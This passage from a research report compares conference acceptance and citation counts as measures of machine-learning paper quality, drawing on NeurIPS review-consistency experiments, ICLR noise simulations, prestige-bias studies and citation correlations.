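Comparisons between companies do not show how much a well-known name adds to a citation count either. In *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023), company papers averaged 41.3 citations with Google excluded, compared with 17.2 for university papers. Without the three companies that published the most AI research, the company average was 24.3. The best-known companies clearly account for much of the lead in average citations, but they may also do the most useful work.

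The estimates from other settings allow only a rough guess at how much of the labs' twofold lead is bias. If a famous name adds 35%, as it did for recent papers in the life sciences, and publicity adds the 13% from the invented sharing example, together they multiply citations by about 1.5. Better work, popular topics and other differences would have to account for the remaining factor of 1.3. If the name adds only 12% and publicity the same 13%, bias accounts for a factor of less than 1.3. Both calculations could underestimate the bias, since neither includes press coverage or a lab's own announcements, and a lab's name may matter more for a new preprint than an honour does for a published biology paper.

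## Conference acceptance as a filter

Anonymous review should protect conference acceptance from some of the publicity and fame that can inflate citation counts. But only three or four people review each paper, so the outcome also depends on who they happen to be.

### How reviews become a decision

Leading conferences do not accept papers on review scores alone. At NeurIPS, an area chair recommends a decision and reports to a senior area chair, who tries to keep standards consistent across several area chairs and helps with borderline papers. The program chairs, who run the process, make the final decision. In 2025, the 1,663 area chairs handled an average of about 13 submissions each, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

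Chairs sometimes overrule reviewers. In 2025 many area chairs argued for papers that reviewers disliked, and the program chairs often sided with them. Other area chairs found serious problems that reviewers had missed, so the conference rejected some highly rated papers. Some authors complained that they had no chance to respond to the new criticism. The program chairs also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private discussion with the area chair.

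Most acceptance decisions follow the review scores. ICLR publishes its ratings, and Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, compared papers' initial review scores with their outcomes. In 2025 ICLR accepted 93% of the top tenth of papers by initial score, 26% of the tenth just above the middle, and 0.3% of the bottom tenth.

Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, analysed 28,476 ICLR decisions and found that disagreement among reviewers only slightly lowers a paper's chance of acceptance. By that estimate, a paper with ratings of 8, 8, 5 and 3, which average 6, has about the same chance as a paper with an average of 5.9 and no disagreement.

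### Two committees for the same papers

The most direct way to find out how much depends on the choice of reviewers is to review the same papers twice. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe how they did this as program chairs of NeurIPS 2014. They picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees that worked independently. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the decisions were:

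| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed about 43 papers, or 26%, and most of their agreement was about which papers to reject. Committee 1 accepted 43 papers and Committee 2 accepted 44, with 22 papers in common. The repeat rate, the share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept, was therefore about half (51% of Committee 1's acceptances and 50% of Committee 2's).

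If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, the repeat rate would have been about 25%, and the committees would have disagreed on 37.5% of the papers (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). The real committees did much better but were still closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

The repeat rate is uncertain because each committee accepted few papers. Cortes and Lawrence calculate that the true rate probably lies between 38% and 62%.

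The analysis looked for the source of reviewers' disagreement by splitting each score into three parts: the quality that all reviewers see in the paper (estimated variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper (1.27). Once leniency is removed, individual opinion accounts for about half of the variation.

Half is probably an underestimate of the share of individual opinion in review scores. If it were right, the average scores of two three-person committees should have a correlation of about 0.75, but the actual correlation was 0.55, which would put the share nearer 70%. One likely reason for the mismatch is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other during discussion, which inflates the model's estimate of the quality that any reviewer would see.

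NeurIPS ran the experiment again in 2021, when it had 9,122 submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 882 papers. The two committees accepted 206 and 195 of them, with 99 in common, which gives a repeat rate of 49%. Huang puts the plausible range at 43% to 55%.

The two committees of 2021 disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. This counts as agreement the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed about 27%. Decisions in 2021 were therefore about as noisy as in 2014, although the conference had grown more than fivefold. The 2014 sample is too small to rule out a modest change in either direction.

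Choices about which papers to highlight were even less consistent. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers as "orals" or "spotlights", while the rest get only a poster. One committee chose 29 papers as orals or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Spotlights are a more exclusive filter than acceptance, but apparently not a more reliable one. Of the 48 spotlight recommendations, 26 (54%) went to papers that the other committee rejected, compared with 51% of poster recommendations.

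The organisers later showed chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the responses, the chairs said the paper was borderline. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. These responses covered only 99 of the 203 papers, and the chairs who replied may have been more diligent than the rest.

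In some cases, one committee found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other missed, so acceptance is limited evidence of soundness. Reviewers often report limited confidence in their own assessments. On the 2021 NeurIPS form, a confidence rating of 3 out of 5 meant that the reviewer had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details. At ICLR, where reviewers also rate their confidence out of 5, about 40% of first-round reviews in 2025 had a rating of 3 or lower.

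The experiment may exaggerate the disagreement slightly, because some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed more favourable. In 50 cases they replied only to the committee with the higher scores. But NeurIPS accepted just two of those papers, so this cannot explain many of the 203 split decisions.

Rejections were more consistent than acceptances. A paper that one committee rejected had a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. But authors can resubmit elsewhere, and if the chance stayed at 15%, a rejected paper would have a 39% chance of getting into at least one of the next three conferences. The real figure could be lower, since repeated rejection suggests a weaker paper, or higher, since authors can improve the paper between attempts. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found 427 published in other venues, including several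 leading ones.

A high repeat rate would not prove that the committees chose the best papers. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references. They also looked at how often researchers later cited the 2014 papers, which bears on whether the committees chose well.

### ICLR from 2023 to 2027

No large machine-learning conference appears to have run a two-committee experiment since 2021. Arbuzov and colleagues instead estimated how noisy reviewing has become at ICLR, using the public ratings that reviewers gave before the discussion with authors or early in it. The number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 for the 2023 meeting to 40,458 for the 2027 meeting. Reviewers rate papers in the autumn before each meeting, so the 2027 ratings date from November 2026.

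In their model, each paper has a fixed quality, and each reviewer sees that quality plus a random error. The noise ratio is

v = (variance of the reviewers' errors) / (variance of quality between papers).

The correlation between two reviewers' underlying opinions of the same paper is then

1 / (1 + v).

The estimated noise ratio rose from 2.73 in 2023 to 4.21 in 2027, so the correlation between reviewers fell from 0.27 to 0.19. When one reviewer prefers the first of two papers, a second reviewer will agree about 59% of the time at a correlation of 0.27. At 0.19, they will agree about 56% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

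Averaging several reviews makes them more reliable. If two separate panels of k reviewers judge the same papers, their average opinions have a correlation of k / (k + v), where v is the noise ratio. With three reviewers per panel and the 2027 noise ratio, the correlation is 0.42.

The researchers then simulated a conference for each year. They gave each of 40,000 imaginary papers a quality drawn from a bell curve and a number of reviews typical of that year. They generated ratings with that year's noise and rating scale, and accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings, about ICLR's acceptance rate in 2024 and 2025. A paper "belongs" on the accepted list if it is in the top 32% by quality. They ran the conference again with new reviewers to get the repeat rate.

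| ICLR meeting | Reviewed papers | Reviews per paper | Noise ratio | Accepted papers that belong | Repeat rate | Top-tenth papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 3.75 | 2.73 | 67.5% | 56.4% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 3.86 | 3.31 | 65.7% | 54.3% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 4.05 | 3.58 | 64.8% | 53.6% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 3.90 | 3.91 | 63.9% | 52.4% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 3.09 | 4.21 | 58.5% | 47.0% | 25% |

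The share of accepted papers that belong on the list fell from 67.5% to 58.5%, and the share of top-tenth papers that the simulated conference rejected rose from 13% to 25%. Acceptance is still informative in the 2027 simulation, where 58.5% of accepted papers belong on the list, compared with about 20% of rejected ones. The filter works best far from the cutoff, where the conference rejects most of the weakest papers and accepts most of the strongest.

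These figures come from a model, not from a count of real mistakes. Nobody knows which papers submitted for 2027 are the best, and the model defines "quality" as whatever is common to the judgments of a paper's independent reviewers. A preference for fashionable topics therefore counts as quality if all the reviewers share it, and one reviewer's discovery of a fatal error counts as noise if the others miss it.

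The assumed acceptance rate also affects the results. ICLR accepted about 27% of papers in 2026. If the simulated 2027 conference accepts 28%, only 55% of the papers it accepts deserve acceptance, and it rejects 30% of the top tenth of submissions.

The rise in noise between 2023 and 2025 came from smaller differences between papers' ratings, not from more disagreement among reviewers. ICLR used the same rating scale throughout those years, with 10 as the top rating. The variance among ratings of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, but the estimated variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. Reviewers gave fewer clear recommendations to accept, and more papers bunched around the cutoff, where an ordinary difference of opinion can decide the outcome. It is unclear from the ratings alone whether submissions became more alike or reviewers became reluctant to give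 high ratings.

The text of the reviews does not suggest a general decline in effort either. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reviews contained, how often they suggested concrete improvements, and how closely they referred to the paper. It found no consistent decline in the typical review at ICLR, NeurIPS or ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing. A reviewer can still write a long, specific review and misjudge the paper.

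In the model, the drop of 5.4 percentage points from 2026 to 2027 came mostly from two changes in the reviewing data. ICLR replaced its six-level rating scale with a four-level one, and papers had only about three reviews each when Arbuzov and colleagues took their data. These changes account for 4.7 points of the drop, and extra noise accounts for the other 0.7.

Three reviews on a four-level scale produce many ties. In the 2027 simulation, 21% of papers had an average rating exactly at the cutoff, for example from ratings of 2, 2 and 3, and the model chose among them at random. Real area chairs can read the reviews and the paper before choosing, so they may do better. The researchers' data ended on 6 November and may be missing reviews that arrived later.

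Giving each 2027 paper as many reviews as in 2026 would take about 33,000 more reviews but would only raise the share of accepted papers that deserve acceptance from 58.5% to 60.8%. The researchers favour a different process, in which authors first sort short summaries of each other's papers and only the top papers get full reviews. This did much better in their simulation, but they assumed that people can judge a paper about as well from a summary as from the full text.

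### Does discussion repair the noise?

Scores recorded after the discussion show no similar decline. Huang estimated from final ICLR scores that a new set of reviewers would have changed the decision on about 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend from 2017 to 2025. Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in the noise of final ratings.

The true rate of changed decisions may be somewhat higher than Huang's estimate. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it predicted disagreement on 22% of papers, but the actual figure was 27%. Adding some randomness to the area chairs' decisions raised the prediction to 26%.

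Discussion brings reviewers' ratings of the same paper closer together. At ICLR 2025, excluding withdrawn papers, the correlation between two ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 before discussion to 0.33 after it. Reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5%. A reviewer who raises a score may have learned something from the authors' reply, or may just be deferring to the other reviewers.

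The 2021 experiment suggests that much of the agreement reviewers reach through discussion is specific to their committee. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. If discussion had revealed much about the papers, both committees should have learned some of the same things, and their scores should have moved closer together.

Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated the effect of discussion at ICLR 2025 and found that it lowered the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance from 61.3% to 57.7%. This is weak evidence against discussion, because the simulated reviewers changed their scores without learning anything new about the papers, so the changes were unlikely to improve selection.

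### Famous names and anonymous review

Reviewers tend to favour famous authors when they can see who wrote a paper. In 2017, the Web Search and Data Mining conference (WSDM) showed authors' names to some reviewers and hid them from others. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin reported in *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (2017) that reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. In a randomised trial at a leading economics journal, hiding names lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions (*Prestige over merit*, 2025).

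Reviewers at double-blind conferences may still learn who wrote a paper from arXiv. If this influences decisions, well-known institutions should have a larger advantage among papers with an earlier preprint than among papers without one. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison at ICLR, one using area chairs' decisions and the other using reviewers' ratings.

*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined 10,416 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 with scores close to the cutoff, though its data on prestige began in 2021. Among papers with the same review scores, ICLR accepted those without an author from a top-25 computer-science institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than those with one. The gap was 3.4 points among papers with an earlier preprint and 0.2 points among the others, which suggests that some area chairs knew who the authors were.

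A gap in acceptance at equal scores could also arise because area chairs notice strengths that the scores don't reflect. Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether chairs were holding less prestigious authors to a higher standard. If so, those authors' ICLR papers should have turned out better than others with similar scores, among both accepted and rejected papers. The researchers checked citations, novelty and where rejected papers eventually appeared, but found no reliable evidence of a higher standard.

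Area chairs may favor papers from prestigious institutions because they treat prestige as a rough sign of quality, and they may be right on average. A later comparison of the papers might not detect this, but double-blind review is meant to prevent it.

The effect on the whole conference is probably small. About 38% of the papers in the study that reached a decision were borderline. If the 3.4-point gap applied only to them, it would amount to about 1.3 points across all papers with a preprint. *Estimating the causal effect of early arxiving on paper acceptance* (2023), an earlier study of five years of ICLR, likewise found that posting a paper early had only a small effect on its chance of acceptance, and that the effect was similar for authors with strong and weak reputations.

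In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers' final ratings of more than 18,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. They called a paper "open" if it was on arXiv before reviewing began, and "blind" if no preprint appeared before the decisions. They ranked authors' institutions in ten tiers, with leading universities and labs such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the top tier.

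Papers from more prestigious institutions got higher ratings in both groups, but the difference was larger for open papers. When the researchers averaged the tiers of a paper's authors, moving from the bottom tier to the top was associated with a rise of about 0.45 points for blind papers and 0.64 for open ones, on a scale from 0 to 10. The extra 0.19 points is the estimated effect of visible reputation. The estimate fell to 0.06 points, which was not statistically significant, when they used the first author's institution instead.

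An effect of 0.19 points is modest. ICLR's 2026 ratings were spaced two points apart, so one of four reviewers choosing the next rating up raises a paper's average by 0.5. The estimated effect is equivalent to this happening for about three in eight of the most prestigious papers. It could still matter near the cutoff, where Zhao and colleagues found the largest difference between open and blind papers.

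The comparison cannot establish that the names caused the higher ratings, because authors choose whether to post a preprint. The open papers came from more prestigious institutions on average. Prestigious groups may also post their best papers early and hold back weaker ones, while less prestigious groups post everything. Reputation would then seem to matter more for open papers even if no reviewer looked up a name. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound. But many reviewers of open papers probably never saw the preprint, so the effect on those who did could be larger than the average effect.

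To keep the paper constant, the researchers had five AI models review 600 of the submissions. Each model rated every paper four times, once with no author information and once each with a description of an author of low, middling or high reputation. Four of the five models scored the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the description changed from a little-known researcher to a famous one with more than 100,000 citations.

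This is good evidence that AI reviewers respond to reputation, but weak evidence about human reviewers. The models were explicitly told how famous the author was, while a human reviewer has to recognise the name or look it up. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the paper gives two averages, 0.32 and 0.18 points, for what appears to be the same setting. The result matters more directly if reviewers let AI models write their reviews and the models can find out who the authors are.

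Neither study measured the advantage of large labs separately. Zhao and colleagues grouped large labs with leading universities. Ibrahim and colleagues based their top 25 on a ranking of computer-science departments, so a paper written entirely by Google employees may have counted as less prestigious. The advantage of a large lab could therefore be bigger or smaller than these estimates.

Anonymous review also hides some labs better than others. A paper on learning theory could come from almost anywhere, but only a few organisations can afford to train a very large language model from scratch. A reviewer of a paper about such an experiment can often guess which labs might have written it, even if it has never appeared on arXiv. Comparing papers with and without preprints would miss the advantage this gives those labs, because it affects both groups.

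## Citations and conference acceptance compared

Acceptance is a noisy measure of quality, and citation counts are a biased one. A fair comparison of which is worse requires papers with both review scores and later citations. Such data exist for NeurIPS, ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

Citation counts are a worse filter than conference acceptance for papers less than about a year old, and for comparing large labs with other groups. For papers that have been out for two or three years, citation counts are better than acceptance at identifying work that other researchers use. Neither reliably shows whether a paper is sound.

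### Seven years after the NeurIPS experiment

In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 two-committee experiment, used Semantic Scholar to look up citations for the 414 papers NeurIPS accepted in 2014. They compared each paper's citations, on the log scale, with its average review score, adjusted for harsh and lenient reviewers. The correlation was 0.05, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.05. Among the accepted papers, there was therefore no detectable association between higher review scores and more citations.

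Two other ratings correlated slightly more strongly with citations. Reviewers also marked each paper as either potentially important or incremental, and the average mark had a correlation of 0.16 with citations. Their confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that confidence partly reflects clarity, because reviewers feel surer about a well-written paper and other researchers find it easier to use. The two committees' confidence ratings for the same papers had a correlation of 0.39, so confidence depends partly on the paper.

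Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers by searching for similar titles with the same contact author. Among these papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.22. The most-cited one had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. They conclude that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

The difference between 0.05 and 0.22 is probably not due to chance, since its standard error is only about 0.06. But both correlations were calculated from only part of the range of scores, which lowers a correlation even if reviewers judge every paper equally accurately.

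### Why studies of accepted papers find so little

A correlation weakens when researchers observe only a selected part of the range, an effect called range restriction. Accepted papers mostly have similar, fairly high scores, so luck, topic and publicity account for more of the variation in their citations than they would across all submissions.

A standard formula estimates the correlation R across all submissions from the correlation r among accepted papers:

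R = k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²),

where k is the standard deviation of scores among all submissions divided by the standard deviation among accepted ones. If r is 0.10 and the full pool has twice the spread, R is 0.20 / √1.03, or about 0.20. The formula assumes that citations (on the log scale) rise in a straight line with the score, that they scatter equally around the line at every score, and that the conference selects by score alone.

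It is realistic to assume twice as much spread among all submissions as among accepted papers. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 statistics*, papers' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.25 across all submissions and 0.68 among accepted ones, so k, the ratio of the two, was about 1.8, as it was in 2023 and 2024.

*Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of accepted papers. It compares review scores with the logarithm of citations per month for 15,002 papers from OpenReview, the website where ICLR and many other conferences run their reviewing. The overall correlation was 0.19. It was between 0.12 and 0.19 at each ICLR from 2018 to 2023, and about 0.1 or slightly less at each NeurIPS from 2021 to 2023. Among ICLR 2023 papers, the correlation was stronger within some research areas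 and absent in others.

Correcting for range restriction raises the ICLR 2023 correlation from 0.17 to about 0.30. The NeurIPS 2023 correlation rises from 0.10 to about 0.18 if scores there had a similar spread. Hoepner and colleagues also left out papers with no citations, which may have weakened the correlations further.

Noise lowers them too. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

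observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of citations).

The reliability of a measure is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same papers. For review scores it was 0.55 in the 2014 experiment. For citations it is unknown, and 0.80 is used here as a guess. If the true correlation between review scores and citations is 0.50, the observed one is 0.50 × √(0.55 × 0.80), or 0.33, across all submissions. Among accepted papers, if their scores have half the spread, it falls to about 0.17. A fairly strong link between what reviewers agree on and what researchers later cite could therefore look almost negligible in a study of accepted papers.

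These corrections raise the NeurIPS 2014 result much less. Under the same assumptions, it goes from 0.05 to about 0.15, and the standard error allows anything from zero to a little over 0.4. The seven-year follow-up therefore can't show whether reviewers had a reasonable idea of which accepted papers would be influential or no idea at all.

### ICLR's full range of scores

In *An Open Review of OpenReview*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) compared review scores with citations for all submissions to ICLR 2020. The rank correlation was 0.46 overall, but only 0.17 among papers accepted as posters and 0.22 among rejected and withdrawn papers. They attribute most of the overall correlation to exposure, because ICLR accepts the higher-scoring papers and acceptance then brings them more readers.

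Range restriction could explain much of the drop instead. At ICLR 2025, posters' scores had 0.4 times the spread of all submissions' scores. In a group that narrow, a correlation of 0.46 would shrink to about 0.20 even if acceptance brought no citations, close to the 0.17 that Tran and colleagues found. Rejected and withdrawn papers had about three-quarters of the full spread, which would reduce 0.46 only to about 0.37. The actual correlation of 0.22 is well below that, so acceptance probably does bring some citations. This check is rough because the spreads come from a different year with a different rating scale.

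Tran and colleagues also found that the overall correlation fell from 0.58 for 2017 submissions to 0.47 for 2020 ones (their paper gives both 0.46 and 0.47 for 2020). They take this as one sign that reviewing got worse. But the 2020 papers had been out for only about a year, and early citation counts are noisy, so some decline would be likely even if reviewing had stayed the same.

Reviewers can also identify some of the most-cited papers when choosing from the full range of submissions. Huang and Zhou took the ten papers with the highest human scores from a set of 126 ICLR 2025 submissions. Five of them were among the set's 13 most-cited papers, whereas a random ten would have included one on average. Ten papers are too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

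### Choosing among rejected papers

Another way to test review scores is to see whether they identify the better papers among those a conference rejected, none of which benefited from exposure there.

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) compares several ways ICLR could have chosen a few more papers each year, using 10,625 papers it rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020. A golden ticket is a rule some research funders use that lets one reviewer rescue a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. One method took the papers with the highest average scores, another favoured papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, and a third was a lottery. Wang measured each paper's citation percentile among submissions from the same year, counting citations over two years.

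Papers chosen by average score ranked higher than papers chosen by lottery for every number of extra places Wang tried. When the extra places equalled 1% of the papers ICLR had accepted, the gap was 10.7 percentile points. At 10%, it was 6.6 points, with a plausible range from 4.1 to 8.7. The scores therefore helped, but they left most of the variation unexplained.

Favouring papers with a single enthusiastic reviewer did no better than choosing by lottery. This fits the evidence that much of one reviewer's opinion is noise, which averaging across reviewers reduces. Xie, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Are reviewer scores consistent with citations?*, found that ICLR papers whose reviewers disagreed tended to get more citations. In Wang's data, however, choosing the rejected papers with the most disagreement did not clearly beat a lottery.

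Wang could find citation data for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. Under three different assumptions about the missing data, the gain at 10% ranged from 5.1 to 9.9 points, but the true gain could lie outside that range. A high-scoring rejected paper may also be accepted at a later conference and find readers there, so some of the gain could still come from exposure.

Huang's study of ICLR topics also supports this. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those that had narrowly missed acceptance had a median of 9 citations, compared with 5 for clear rejections. *ReviewGuard* (2026) reports a much higher correlation of 0.49 between reviewers' scores and citations, but only for the 1,000 most-cited papers that conferences had rejected and that were later published elsewhere. Because these papers were chosen for their high citation counts, the result is a poor guide to ordinary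 rejected papers.

### What authors knew that reviewers missed

Reviewers' scores predict citations to some degree, but authors' rankings of their own submissions, made before the reviews came in, predicted them better. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked authors with several submissions to ICML 2023 to rank them by quality. The survey opened just after the submission deadline, and 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 papers. The researchers found citation data for 1,527 of the papers and counted their citations over the 16 months starting in July 2023.

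The papers that authors ranked first among their own averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked last. The ratio was about the same among accepted papers (27.4 and 13.8) and rejected ones (12.4 and 6.4). Comparing papers by the same author removes most of the influence of a famous name or employer and some of the influence of topic.

The medians are much closer than the averages, at 8 and 6 for accepted papers and 3 and 2 for rejected ones. Authors were mainly good at spotting their rare highly cited papers. One paper that its authors ranked first had 979 citations, and without it the average would fall from 27.4 to about 24.

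Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one of their authors. ICML accepted 15 of the 22. Su and colleagues count the other seven, about a third, as rejected, a category that includes withdrawn papers. Acceptance was still associated with high citation counts. If ICML accepted 30% to 40% of the 1,527 papers, an accepted paper was three to five times as likely as a rejected one to pass 150 citations.

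Review scores distinguished an author's more-cited papers from their less-cited ones less well than self-rankings did. Among accepted papers, those with an author's highest final score averaged 25.6 citations and those with the lowest averaged 17.6, a gap that could be due to chance. Among rejected papers, the averages were 10.0 and 9.2. Su and colleagues conclude that self-rankings predict citations better than review scores do. The evidence for this is weaker for accepted papers, because a statistically significant gap may not be reliably different from a non-significant one. Range restriction also affects this comparison, since one author's accepted papers tend to have similar scores.

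Authors may recognise their best ideas, or they may make their favourite papers succeed by giving more talks about them and releasing better code. Su and colleagues found that first-ranked and last-ranked papers had appeared on arXiv at about the same time, and that removing self-citations did not change the result. They also argue that publicity at the conference can't explain the gap, because it was already there in the first two months after ICML opened. But more than half of the papers were on arXiv before their authors received reviews, so they could have started promoting their favourites months earlier.

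ICML planned to use self-rankings in its decisions for the first time in 2026. Authors had little reason to be dishonest in 2023, when nothing depended on their answers. Su and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the rankings truthful is a challenge.

### Acceptance can bring citations

So far, this report has used citations to judge whether reviewers chose well, which is fair only if acceptance doesn't itself bring citations. People browse a conference's programme, walk past its posters, and may trust a paper more because it was accepted. If these effects are large enough, accepted papers would have more citations than rejected ones even if committees had chosen them by lottery.

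This kind of exposure may partly explain why language-processing papers at general machine-learning conferences have about 75% more citations than similar ones at specialist conferences. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* matched each paper at a general conference with the three most similar specialist papers from the same year. Among the 4,015 authors who had published at both kinds of venue, the gap was 118%. But the matching relied on titles and abstracts, which show a paper's topic much better than its quality. The study explicitly does not claim that moving a paper to a general conference would raise its citations.

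The link between selectivity and citations is just as ambiguous. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* found that conferences with lower acceptance rates had higher median citation counts. Strict reviewers may pick better papers, authors may send their weaker work to easier conferences, or prestigious conferences may give papers more visibility.

In computer vision, at least, selectivity cannot fully explain how often a conference's papers are cited. *Do top conferences contain well cited papers or junk?* (2019) looked at CVPR, the field's leading conference. CVPR chose 4% of submissions for talks in 2008 and accepted 30% as posters in 2014, yet the two groups had roughly the same distribution of citations. The researchers find it easier to believe that the conference had changed than that all its authors had started writing more influential papers. The field's growth is a likely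 cause.

*Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* notes that nobody can run a trial in which a conference accepts papers at random, though a limited version seems feasible. Decisions near the cutoff already depend heavily on which reviewers a paper gets, so a conference could fill its last hundred places by lottery among the borderline papers. Comparing the later citations of the papers that won and lost the lottery would measure how many citations acceptance adds.

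### Why neither measure can validate the other

If review scores and citations each have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. It is also 0.25 if each has a correlation of 0.5 with the authors' fame and none with quality. Someone who knows only that the correlation is 0.25 therefore can't tell whether both measure quality or neither does.

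A correlation near zero would also be ambiguous, because one of the measures might be worthless or each might reflect a different part of quality. A reviewer who recommends a careful proof on a neglected question may be right about its soundness even if hardly anyone cites it. In 2014, NeurIPS asked reviewers to rate potential impact separately from overall quality and warned them that technically strong papers may generate little follow-up research. The low correlation between quality scores and citations therefore does not necessarily mean that reviewing failed.

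Agreement between citation databases doesn't solve the problem any more than agreement between committees does, since the databases all count the same authors' choices.

Huang tried a third measure, meant to capture how far a paper turned later research in a new direction, and found practically no correlation with ICLR review scores (at most 0.005 in absolute value). But the measure is calculated from the citation network, and Huang tested it partly by checking whether it picked out the most-cited papers. It therefore can't serve as an independent check on whether review scores or citations better reflect quality.

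Evidence of quality independent of citations and acceptance would have to come from the papers themselves. Researchers could test soundness by trying to reproduce the results of a random sample of accepted and rejected papers, with both high and low citation counts. Experts could also reread the papers after five years, without knowing the authors, the conference decision or the citation count, and judge their originality and significance as well as their soundness. No large study of machine-learning papers appears to have done either.

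### Comparing them as filters

Without an independent measure of quality, nobody can calculate the error rate of citation counts or conference acceptance as filters. But the two differ in practical ways that matter when choosing between them.

| Criterion | Conference acceptance | Citation count |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | A second committee would accept about half of the same papers | Stable from month to month, but databases disagree |
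| Delay | About four months at NeurIPS | One to three years |
| Prestige bias | Small on average | Probably larger |
| Coverage | Only papers that authors submit | Any paper in the database, including technical reports |
| Manipulation | Requires influencing a few reviewers or chairs | Requires only extra references in other papers |
| Cost | Tens of thousands of reviews for one large conference | Almost nothing per paper |

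Citation counts look more repeatable than they are. A paper with 500 citations today will have at least about 500 next month, but it might not reach 500 again if its history started over. Under the rule of cumulative advantage that Newman fitted to network science, there is about a 23% chance that one of two equally good papers published together will eventually have at least twice as many citations as the other. Researchers can't see this luck as they can with committee decisions, because they observe each paper's history only once. Database errors can add to it, as they did in Huang and Zhou's first citation data.

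The most direct comparison on prestige comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who studied decisions and citations for borderline ICLR papers. At equal review scores, papers without an author from a top-25 institution were slightly less likely to be accepted, by at most about 0.03 standard deviations. They also had fewer citations, by about 0.07 standard deviations if ICLR accepted them and 0.10 if it rejected them. This was after adjusting for how widely cited the authors already were, so the full gap may be larger. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that some of it may reflect better papers. Where a preprint had revealed the authors, the gap in acceptance was also about 0.07, so without anonymity, acceptance favored top institutions about as much as citations did.

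Tran and colleagues found no sign of favouritism towards large labs in ICLR's 2020 decisions, although 26 of 115 area chairs were affiliated with Google or DeepMind. At equal review scores, the 303 papers from Google and DeepMind had no detectable advantage, and neither did the 110 from Facebook. The 92 papers from Microsoft were at a disadvantage equivalent to half a point on the review score. These results show nothing comparable to the labs' twofold lead in citations, but they cover only the final decision, so reviewers may still have favoured the labs in their scores.

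Conference acceptance can't be used to judge papers that were never submitted. A reader who considered only accepted papers would miss Alibaba's highly cited Qwen2.5 report. Rejected papers can also gain recognition through citations, as the seven rejected from ICML did, but a high count does not replace peer review.

Reviewing also takes a lot of time. If each of the 76,139 reviews for ICLR 2026 took four hours, the total was about 300,000 hours, or a year's work for 150 people. But readers who check whether a paper was accepted spend none of that time, and reviewers also help authors fix mistakes, so the reviewing time bears more on how conferences should run than on whether readers should filter papers by acceptance or citations.

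Acceptance is most useful for judging a new paper from an unfamiliar group. Two preprints posted in October may both have no citations in January, when ICLR accepts one of them. The decision is noisy, but several people have read the paper and looked for faults, while the citation count contains almost no information yet. Acceptance is also fairer than citations for comparing a job candidate from a large lab with one from a small university, as long as nobody treats a single rejection as proof of weak work.

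Citation counts are most useful for comparing older papers on the same topic from similar groups. If a student finds forty NeurIPS papers from 2023 on one training method, acceptance doesn't distinguish them, since all forty were accepted. Their review scores would only weakly predict which ones proved useful. The citation counts reflect the choices of hundreds of researchers who have since tried the methods or compared their own work with them.

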